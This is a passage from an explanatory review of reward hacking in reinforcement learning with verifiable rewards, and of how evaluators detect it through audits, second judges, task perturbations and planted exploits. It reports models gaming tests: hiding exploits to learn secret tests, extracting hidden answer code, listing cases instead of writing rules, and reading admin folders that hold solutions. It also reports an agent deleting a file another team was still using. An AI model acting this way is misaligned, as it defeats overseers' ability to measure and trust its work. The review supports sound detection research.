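The second and third rows each cover three runs, and the other rows cover one each. With the same penalty and budget rule, whether the exploit disappeared depended on the order in which groups were checked. Checking single answers at random also failed, leaving 46% to 56% errors at the end. The low-pass design used about half as many labels as either random design because the budget is a fraction of the accepted answers, and fewer answers were accepted as the errors disappeared. The reward mattered just as much. With the plain failure reward, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes did no better than checking eight random groups. When every accepted answer was checked, three runs with the plain failure reward still ended with 1.4% to 21.1% errors, while the reflected penalty eliminated the errors in all three of its runs.

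This method works only if enough of the accepted answers are checked. Checking 10% of them left an error rate of 40% to 45%, while checking 20% brought it below 0.3%. To predict which designs would work, Li and colleagues took about 1,000 problems before a run began, applied the planned audits to the starting model's answers and added up the advantages that accepted wrong answers would still receive. A positive total means that training would on balance reinforce those errors. In 33 of 39 runs, the sign of the total correctly predicted whether the error rate would fall below 2% or stay above 10%. The researchers had recorded their predictions in advance for 16 of the runs. Thirteen of these predictions were correct, and the other three runs ended between the two thresholds. The size of the total was less informative. One design had a more negative total than the low-pass design but ended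 with more errors.

Labels chosen to correct a policy are not suited to measuring how many of its answers are hacked. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the answers checked under the low-pass design were errors, compared with 44% to 46% under random group order. A developer who took the first figure as the hacked share would overestimate it. An accurate estimate would require weighting the labels or checking a separate random sample.

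Inverse-probability weighting can also be used during training, but it can reduce the number of new problems the model solves. Li and colleagues tested it on Countdown-Code, in which a model has to combine given numbers into a target value and can cheat by rewriting the target. They checked 28% of accepted answers, so to match the effect of a full audit on average, they had to give each caught error a reward of −5.94, compared with −0.8 under the reflected penalty. The exploit nearly disappeared, but the resulting models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than those trained with the low-pass design. With a second correction, which reweighted whole groups, the loss was 8 to 11.5 points. A full audit, which this second correction reproduces on average, came within about two points of the low-pass design, so the loss must come from the randomness of the corrections. Moya and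 colleagues propose another use of partial audits, a projected correction that leaves the reward unchanged.

On LeetCode, removing the exploit didn't make the model noticeably better at programming. Models from the low-pass and random designs solved about the same share of new problems, although about half of the random-design models' answers were accepted errors. This evidence comes from models with three or four billion parameters, short runs, and exploits that were already common when the audits began. The strong verifier was also easy to run and assumed to be reliable, and developers seldom have such a verifier for the tasks where they most need labels.

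### How METR counts runs that cheat

METR faces a version of the problem with far more capable models. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task would take a human expert, in hours, if the model is predicted to succeed at it half the time. METR has the model attempt more than a hundred automatically scored software tasks, then fits a curve that relates its success rate to the time people need.

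METR runs the model six times on each task, for about 1,000 runs in total. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs that may have gamed the scoring, and several human reviewers examine each flagged run and settle its final score. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs alone could finish in about a day. Reviewing only flagged runs is efficient when most exploits leave visible traces. But an exploit that isn't flagged still counts as a success, so the cheating that reviewers confirm is a minimum. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged successes would show how much cheating goes unflagged.

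METR (2026) used this procedure in June 2026 to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model for which the treatment of cheating mattered more than anything else. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. It counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

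METR's standard practice is to count such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement, and it regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the highest is more than twenty times the lowest.

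Each figure rests on a different assumption about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that it would have failed, which is too harsh if it could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on. Counting cheating as success assumes that it would always have succeeded. Leaving the runs out assumes that the remaining runs are representative, which is doubtful if models cheat more on tasks they find hard. Even perfect labels would not show which assumption is right. They can show that a particular run did not solve the task, which is enough to estimate how many of the policy's accepted outputs are correct. But a capability evaluation is meant to measure whether the policy *could* solve the task, and that requires new runs in which the exploit is impossible or the model does not attempt it.

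METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It was also somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, but warned that a later model with much less visible cheating might have learned to evade detection. A fall in the number of flagged runs could then mean either less cheating or better-hidden cheating, just as a rise in the score could mean either more ability or more cheating.

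### Cost, labelling errors and rare exploits

The most practical objection to relying on labels is that they take the most time to produce for the hardest problems. An expert who can judge a short program in two minutes needs ten hours to produce 300 labels, but would need 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks, if each judgement took two hours. METR has no reliable human completion times for some of its longer tasks and relies on estimates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers, who had to judge the designs themselves, found none of them useful.

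Labelling easy problems instead is cheaper but can make a flawed verifier look nearly sound. Li and colleagues tested the models from their random-group audits on new LeetCode problems and divided the problems into thirds by how often the starting model had solved them. The models attempted the exploit, defining their own tests, in 99% of answers to the easiest third and 94% of answers to the hardest. But they usually solved the easiest problems as well, so only 1.9% of their answers there were errors that the verifier accepted, compared with 31.8% on the hardest third. An evaluator with little money for labels does better to collect a few dozen on hard problems and accept a wide margin of error.

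Labellers also make mistakes, which matter more when the policy appears to make few errors. Suppose labellers miss a tenth of the wrong programs and wrongly reject 2% of the correct ones. If they report an error rate of 30%, the true rate is about 32%, which hardly changes the conclusion. But if every program is correct, they will still report about six errors in 300, so their labels cannot show that the error rate is below 1%. Having a second labeller check those six programs can remove most of the false alarms. Missed errors are harder to find because they are among the programs the labellers approved. If labellers miss half of the wrong programs, a sample of 300 with no reported errors supports an upper bound of 2% on the error rate instead of 1%.

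These calculations assume that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's. If a reviewer overlooks the same defect as the test suite, no number of labels will reveal it. The risk grows when the labels are used in training, because the policy then learns to satisfy the reviewer too. Li and colleagues warn that a strong verifier with blind spots would push the policy towards those blind spots. Automatic labels can also reject correct programs, as Zhang's extra tests often did. Cieślak and Łubiński object that a better policy may leave an audit with too few revealing mistakes, which would be a problem even with perfect labels.

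Random samples are also poor at finding rare exploits. If one in 1,000 of the new programs uses an exploit, an evaluator who labels 300 has a 74% chance of missing it, and would need to label about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Missing an exploit that rare changes the estimated share of correct programs by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But it matters when a single instance could do serious harm, such as deleting a user's records, or when training is still under way and can make the exploit common. In the second case the low-pass design offers some protection, because it first checks groups with only one pass, and a rare exploit will appear in such a group if the policy's other attempts fail.

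## Scoring again with verifiers the policy was not trained against

Trusted labels are slow to collect, so evaluators often score the policy's outputs again with another automatic verifier. They expect an exploit to depend on a mistake particular to one verifier. A correct program should pass any sound check, but a program that passes only because a test suite omits the empty list will probably fail a suite that includes it. If the policy's score rises on the training verifier but not on one not used in training, the evaluator has reason to suspect exploitation.

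The method is less accurate when the two verifiers make the same mistakes. In the running example, suppose that 120 of the 400 programs of the new kind are wrong, although the training verifier accepted all 400. A second verifier generally rejects 2% of correct programs and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first verifier's, it will reject about 108 of the wrong programs and 6 of the correct ones, for an estimated error rate of about 28%, close to the true 30%. But if it shares many of the first verifier's mistakes and accepts 60% of these wrong programs, it will reject only about 54 programs in all, for an estimate of about 13%.

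### Rubric rewards and the exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues made the most detailed use of this method in their medical and science experiments. Their reward came from a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each question. A verifier marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO in four main runs, using a weak and a strong verifier in both medicine and science. They compared the verifiers with a panel of three judges from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained model's answers, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of the criteria in both fields.

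Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the policy answer 300 test questions and looked at the newly credited criteria, those that the training verifier credited now but not at the previous checkpoint. The *exploitation rate* is the fraction of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. An invented question about a child's fever shows the calculation:

| Criterion | Weight | Training verifier, previous checkpoint | Training verifier, now | Panel judges who reject it |
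|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a dose based on body weight | 5 | Met | Met | 0 |
| Names two warning signs | 4 | Not met | Met | 3 |
| Recommends fluids | 3 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| Explains when to call a doctor | 2 | Not met | Met | 2 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 9. The panel unanimously rejects one with a weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 4/9, or 44%. The last criterion doesn't count as an error because one judge accepts it. If two rejections were enough, the rate would be 67%.

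With the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The rates for two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% on the medical questions with the weak verifier and rose by about 25 points. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

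A rising exploitation rate can mean that wrong credits have become more common or that real improvements have become rarer, so it helps to check the panel's scores too. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The policy's scores followed a similar pattern on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier reached 31.6%. The weak verifier's policy improved despite the exploitation, but training stopped helping less than halfway through.

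The researchers also had a model classify all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs. In 36%, the verifier had accepted part of a requirement as the whole. In 35%, it had credited something the answer only implied, or a claim without the required explanation. In the remaining 29%, it had accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A stronger model may therefore make the same kinds of mistakes less often without being an independent judge.

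### The self-internalisation gap

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalisation gap*, which compares the policy's ordinary behaviour with its behaviour when the rubric is in its prompt. The policy writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in view. The researchers then compute how probable those answers are under the same policy with and without the rubric:

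*Δ* = average of [*ℓ*(answer | question) − *ℓ*(answer | question and rubric)]

Here *ℓ* is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative because the policy generates the answers when given the rubric. If *ℓ* is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4, so a typical token is about two-thirds as probable without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it generates with the rubric.

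Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that both rise during training often correlate strongly, so the turning points are better evidence. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing in mid-training, within 100 steps of the peak in panel reward, while the training reward peaked at or near the end. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, across three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's best value would have lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the highest training reward.

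The gap does not identify which answers are wrong. It is also useful only if the policy answers well when it has the rubric, because those answers are the standard for comparison. That was true here, since the panel gave the medical answers written with the rubric more than twice the reward of the policy's ordinary answers.

### When the criteria leave something out

A second verifier that applies the same criteria as the first will miss whatever those criteria omit. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this effect on 500 questions, using the medical model trained with the strong verifier. The panel judges preferred the trained model to the base model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they did not. The same three judge models made both comparisons, so a difference in the judges' ability cannot explain the reversal.

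Without the rubric, the judges rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lower for factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10), conciseness (2.91) and overall (1.02). This is probably because about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters over training. On HealthBench questions, where penalties make up 22.5% of the criteria weight, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. This fits the explanation, although the questions also differ in other ways.

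The judges without the rubric were also biased, because their instructions put long answers at a disadvantage. They had to rate conciseness, count false claims and mark down answers that list many items but get several wrong. The reversal shows that the two standards conflict. Deciding which is closer to what patients need would require asking doctors or patients.

### How independent are model judges?

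Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with human experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. They used macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts and is 100 when the judge always matches the experts. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, similar to the agreement among human experts. The weak verifier scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, but the strong verifier scored 80 in both, about the same as the panel members. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of new credits in the strong verifier's runs, and some of those rejections may therefore be mistakes. The researchers describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds because the rates require unanimity among the judges, but this is true only if the judges rarely make the same mistake.

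Several studies suggest that different models' errors are often correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. An evaluator who picks the strongest available judges for a panel may therefore find that their errors are less independent than expected.

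Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel loses in this way. If *k* judges have an average correlation *φ* between their errors, then

effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

Kohli's nine judges, drawn from seven model families, decided whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were worth only 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, three judges would be worth 1.7 votes, and no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. Choosing judges from different families barely helped, because errors were almost as correlated across families as within them. People often disagree about such questions, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed,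 the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes.

Judges that apply rubrics have the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its wrong answer, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same vendors repeated these errors too. Part of the overlap may arise because the judges applied the rating scales more strictly than the human raters did.

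All three studies used outputs that nobody had optimised against a judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens after such training. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without an answer key, and training favoured the answers it accepted. Zhou also suppressed the model's written reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. After training, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy had not improved. Zhou then had other models judge the wrong answers:

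| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the most conservative of three runs. On average, the unanimous panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training. The policy had never trained against Llama, Gemma or the larger Qwen model, but all three accepted a larger share of its wrong answers after training. When Zhou used the unanimous panel as the training reward instead, the panel accepted 73% of the wrong answers by the end, and Qwen3-14B, which was still not used in training, accepted 85%.

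*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of an error that could easily transfer in this way. A policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge used in training, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted the answer. Nothing in the solution is specific to that judge, so any reader who checks the style and the steps but not the last sum might accept it too. A calculator would catch the error, so for mistakes of this kind a simple program can be a more independent second verifier than a much larger language model.

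The problem also occurs in open-ended writing. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a policy trained against one judge could also earn high scores from a stronger judge and on a public benchmark without producing good answers.

How a judge reaches its verdict can matter more than which company made the judge. When Zhou told Qwen3-4B to recompute the solution and then judge the answer shown, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%, although it could still see the policy's answer. The judge could solve about 93% of these problems, but under the first instruction, seeing a plausible answer kept it from using that ability. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem, so it is least useful when a policy seems to have solved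 problems that other models cannot. It also requires answers that are easy to compare. On programming problems, committing to its own solution first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge less reliable.

### What disagreement can show

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) points out that two experts who disagree cannot both be entirely right, whereas full agreement rules nothing out. Suppose two verifiers give opposite verdicts on 90 of 300 programs. Each of those 90 programs has received one wrong verdict, so at least one verifier has made 45 or more errors, an error rate of at least 15%. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning to detect, without correctness labels, that at least one judge in a group falls below a required standard. The alarm never goes off falsely,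 but it doesn't identify the faulty judge.

How scores change during training can help to identify exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and scored it every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs twenty times as much. On difficult medical questions, both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in a judge would make its scores always too high or too low, but could not turn a rise into a fall.

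They acknowledge that the second judge's errors might change as the policy changes. But its scores would fall misleadingly only if it became harsher towards answers that were no worse than before. That could happen if it gave lower scores to a new style, but in Zhou's experiment the judges became more lenient towards wrong answers as training went on. A fall in the second judge's score is therefore better evidence of exploitation than a rise is of improvement. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in the training judge so that they can observe directly when the policy begins to exploit them, without relying on a second judge.

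An evaluator can also use disagreement between judges to decide which outputs need trusted labels. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and were right on 90.9% of them. On the other 681, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Labelling only the disputed questions would have found about 250 of the panel's 280 errors. But this works much less well after a policy has trained against a judge. In Zhou's experiment, the three-family panel unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, more than half of the total, and an evaluator who labelled only the disputed answers would have missed all of them. The evaluator therefore also needs to label a random sample of the undisputed outputs, as with METR's unflagged runs.

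## Changing the task to see whether the solution survives

Besides checking the same answer with a second verifier, an evaluator can change the problem and see whether the policy still succeeds. A solution to a class of problems depends only on the features that define the class, whereas an exploit often depends on incidental details, such as the specific inputs in a test suite. Changing those details should break the exploit but not the solution. This approach suits evaluators who require success across the whole class.

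### Renaming the objects in a puzzle

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, from April 2026, introduces a precise version called *isomorphic perturbation testing*. In its puzzles, a model reads a description of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a short logical rule that picks out the eastbound ones. The smallest example has two trains, an eastbound one with a red car (train0) and a westbound one with a blue car (train1).

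A model that reasons as intended might write "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Another model might just list the examples: "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound". The usual verifier checks only the two trains' directions, so it accepts both answers.

The test then renames every object. Train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2 and the cars get new names too, but the colours and directions stay the same. The two versions of the puzzle are *isomorphic*, meaning they have the same structure under different names. The evaluator checks the output the model has already written against the renamed trains. The red-car rule still works because t1 has the red car. The list fails because it refers to train0 and train1, names that no longer exist. An output that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut.

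Renaming also catches answers that look like rules but only list specific cases. For one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or any of several other cars, each identified by name. A reviewer in a hurry might well have accepted this as a rule.

The researchers gave each model 1,000 puzzles in 20 levels of difficulty. The last two columns of the table below cover the 250 puzzles in the hardest five levels. "Solved" means the answer also passed after renaming.

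| Model | Shortcuts, levels 1–10 | Shortcuts, levels 11–20 | Hardest puzzles: accepted by the usual verifier | Hardest puzzles: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 1 | 82 | 68% | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 30% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 331 | 77% | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 5% | 2% |
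| Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) | 0 | 0 | 0% to 2% | 0% to 2% |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0 | 0 | 0% to 14% | 0% to 14% |

GPT-5 nano solved almost none of the hardest puzzles, and its hacked share on them was about 96%. The usual verifier would still have ranked it well above the full GPT-5 on those puzzles.

Shortcuts were much more common on hard puzzles, with 41 in levels 1–10 and 459 in levels 11–20. Nano produced nearly three-quarters of the shortcuts, but the pattern holds without it. Raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased both solving and exploitation. The share of the hardest puzzles it solved rose from 8% to 44%, and its shortcuts across all puzzles rose from none to 83. (The paper's text gives 40 and 458 shortcuts for the two ranges of levels, and 84 for GPT-5 mini at high effort.)

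These models are no longer current. OpenAI released GPT-5 and its smaller versions in August 2025 and the GPT-4 models earlier, and the Olmo and Ministral models date from late 2025.

The eight models without RLVR took no shortcuts, but this comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and the three Ministral models in the group wrote valid logical syntax only about half the time. The Olmo models provide better evidence because their training is public. Olmo 3 32B took no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1, which had more RLVR under the same setup, took 13.

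The researchers also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps each, one with the usual verifier and the other with a verifier that renamed the objects first. In the run with the usual verifier, the rewards from the two verifiers rose together until about step 250. After that, the usual verifier's reward kept climbing while the other levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. The verifier was the only difference between the runs, so the usual verifier must have caused the shortcuts. With only one run of each kind, though, we can't tell how much the timing or size of the gap would vary.

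### Testing the rest of the class

Passing a renaming test shows only that an answer does not depend on names. In the two-train puzzle, "has a red car" and "has no blue car" both pass, but they give different directions for a train whose only car is green. In a longer puzzle, a model could come closer to cheating by describing each eastbound train by its colours and lengths and joining the descriptions with "or". This answer would still be a list, but it would pass under any names. The evaluator needs new trains and their correct directions to expose these answers.

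Tests on new problems sometimes show that an apparent gain is shallow. Researchers have tried RLVR on two classic exercises that have a single best answer. One is to fit as many activities as possible into a schedule without overlaps. The other is to find the longest increasing subsequence, the longest series of rising numbers that one can pick out of a list in order. Training improved the scores under several reward designs, but often by reinforcing superficial heuristics rather than new ways of reasoning. A model that has to state only the length of the longest subsequence, for instance, could score well by learning which lengths are common.

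New problems from the same source as the training problems are a weak test, however. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and an "oracle" copy directly on its test problems. They then compared the two on the test problems:

Oracle Performance Gap = (oracle's accuracy − ordinary copy's accuracy) / oracle's accuracy

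If the test problems required anything new, the oracle should have a large advantage. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO scored 64.2% and its oracle scored 64.4%, a gap of 0.3%. Across four benchmarks and two model sizes, the gap never exceeded 1.6%, and in three of the eight cases the ordinary copy did slightly better than the oracle.

Chen and colleagues conclude that success on unseen problems is no longer a sufficient measure of generalisation. Their MATH result has a simpler explanation, since the 3-billion-parameter model started at 62.2% and neither copy learned much. But on a benchmark of health-care exam questions, the larger model improved from 52% to 75% with a gap of only 0.7%. It learned nearly everything from the training problems that it could have learned from the test problems, so its test score could not show whether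 it had learned a general method or a habit that works on questions of that type.

Harder tests are more informative. Chen and colleagues trained five copies of a model, each on one difficulty level of MATH. The copies had nearly the same average score over all levels, but those trained on easy problems did much worse on hard ones. The researchers also trained a model on 2,000 mathematics problems with very similar content, then tested it on five sets of 80 problems, each less similar to the training problems than the last. Accuracy rose 17.5 points on the most similar set but hardly changed on the other four. The researchers report that the model became worse on the least similar set, but the drop of 2.5 points is only two problems out of 80 and could easily be chance.

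Their third test, which is *counterfactual*, changes a premise so that a memorised answer becomes wrong. Suppose a model is told that a dozen means ten and is asked how many eggs are in four dozen. It will answer 40 if it follows the premise and 48 if it repeats a familiar pattern. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning struggled in counterfactual tests too.

Evaluators can also keep the problem as it is and demand more of the answer. A common measure, pass@K, is the chance that at least one of *K* attempts has the right final answer. A stricter version, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the chain of thought (the written reasoning) is sound as well. The two can differ enormously when *K* is large. Suppose a model guesses the right number in 5% of its attempts but reasons soundly to it in only 0.1%. With 64 attempts,

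pass@64 = 1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%

CoT-Pass@64 = 1 − 0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 6%

The first figure suggests that the model can solve the problem, while the second suggests that it mostly gets lucky. This matters because lucky guesses inflate a model's pass@K before training, which is a common benchmark for whether RLVR has taught it anything new. But when there are thousands of attempts, another language model will usually judge the reasoning, and its errors become part of the measure. In this example, even a judge that wrongly approves only 1% of the lucky guesses would make one mistaken approval for every two sound attempts.

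### Choosing changes that should not matter

Names are logically irrelevant in the train puzzles, but evaluators seldom have such a guarantee. The dose of a drug should not depend on the patient's name, but it may depend on the patient's age or kidney function, and an evaluator needs some medical knowledge to tell which changes should leave the answer the same. Evaluators therefore need some of the expertise that trusted labels would require, though perhaps much less, because a single decision that names don't matter can apply to thousands of outputs.

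The errors an evaluator finds also depend on which change they make. ChatGPT's faulty program for finding the elements that two lists share returns the same wrongly ordered answer when the lists are swapped. It passes this test because swapping the lists shouldn't change the result. Repeating an element in one of the lists doesn't expose the bug either, so an evaluator who tried only these two changes would call the program robust. Adding a number larger than all the others to both lists does expose the bug, because that number should appear at the end of the result. If both lists contain 1 and 6 and the evaluator adds 8, the program puts the 8 first.

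An honest solution can also fail. A rule such as "a train is eastbound if it has more cars than train1" may describe a real pattern, but it fails after renaming because it mentions a train by name. Such failures are probably rare in isomorphic testing, which checks an answer the model has already written. They are more common when the model has to solve the changed problem from scratch, because its performance varies between attempts. Suppose a policy honestly solves a certain kind of problem 70% of the time. Even if the change makes the problems no harder for the policy, about 30% of its successes on the original problems will turn into failures on the changed ones. Exploitation should therefore be judged by whether the success rate over many changed problems falls below 70%, not by individual failures.

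The success rate may also fall because the new wording confused a policy that understands the problem, or because the change made the problem harder. If the change is proven harmless, as in the train puzzles, a failure at least shows that the answer depended on something it should not have.

### Planting an exploit and waiting

The converse design leaves a known way to cheat in the task and records whether the policy takes it. ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025) is an early example. It makes the tests in coding tasks contradict the written specification, so no program can satisfy both. A program can pass the tests only by treating them as a special case, so the evaluator knows without reading the code that any passing program fails the intended task.

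The other option is to keep the task solvable and plant an exploit that leaves a trace. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) set out this method in May and applied it to text-based games. In August, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, extended it to 89 realistic tasks in which an agent works at a computer's command line. They put a folder named "admin" on the agent's computer, containing the reference solution and the tests that would decide its score. A program watched those files and flagged any access. The researchers ran five models with five different prompts:

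| Model | No warning | "Avoid hacking vulnerabilities" | "Avoid using an information leak" | "Do not access solutions or tests" | "Don't read the admin folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

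(The prompts are paraphrased, and each figure is the share of 85 to 89 runs in which the agent touched the planted files.)

Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, because a developer can ask a model not to cheat but cannot name a flaw nobody has found. On that measure, a general warning roughly halved cheating in four of the five models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more often with the warning. In one run it considered whether the reference solution counted as a vulnerability, then decided that copying it was valid problem-solving.

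The figures from runs without a warning are harder to interpret. In those runs, a note in the folder listed its contents as reference solutions and test files but included no instruction not to open them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The file watcher flags that run the same way it would flag one where the model copied the solution secretly.

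Agents cheated more on harder tasks, much as the models took more shortcuts on harder train puzzles. But half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of a run, so many agents had found the files before they could have made much of an honest attempt. Getting stuck after trying honestly therefore doesn't explain many of these hacks.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on which exploit the evaluator plants, so a model's rate means little unless the exploit is named. Roth and colleagues tested four of the same models on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, all four cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. On the *EvilGenie* benchmark (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), where agents can hard-code the expected results or edit the test files, the same models cheated at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 cheated the most of the four on the planted-folder tasks and the least on ImpossibleBench.

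### Do the newest models cheat less?

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The reports drew on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, and two of Google's Gemini 4 models scored 8.0% and 18.6%.

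*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Comparisons within a company are the best evidence of progress, because they use the same scenarios. The older Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1%, more than three times the score of Opus 5.5. But the margins are wide because there are only 25 scenarios, and the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

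The score also covers more than verifier exploitation. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. A check of free disk space would reward this bad behaviour, but the agent may have been careless rather than exploiting the check.

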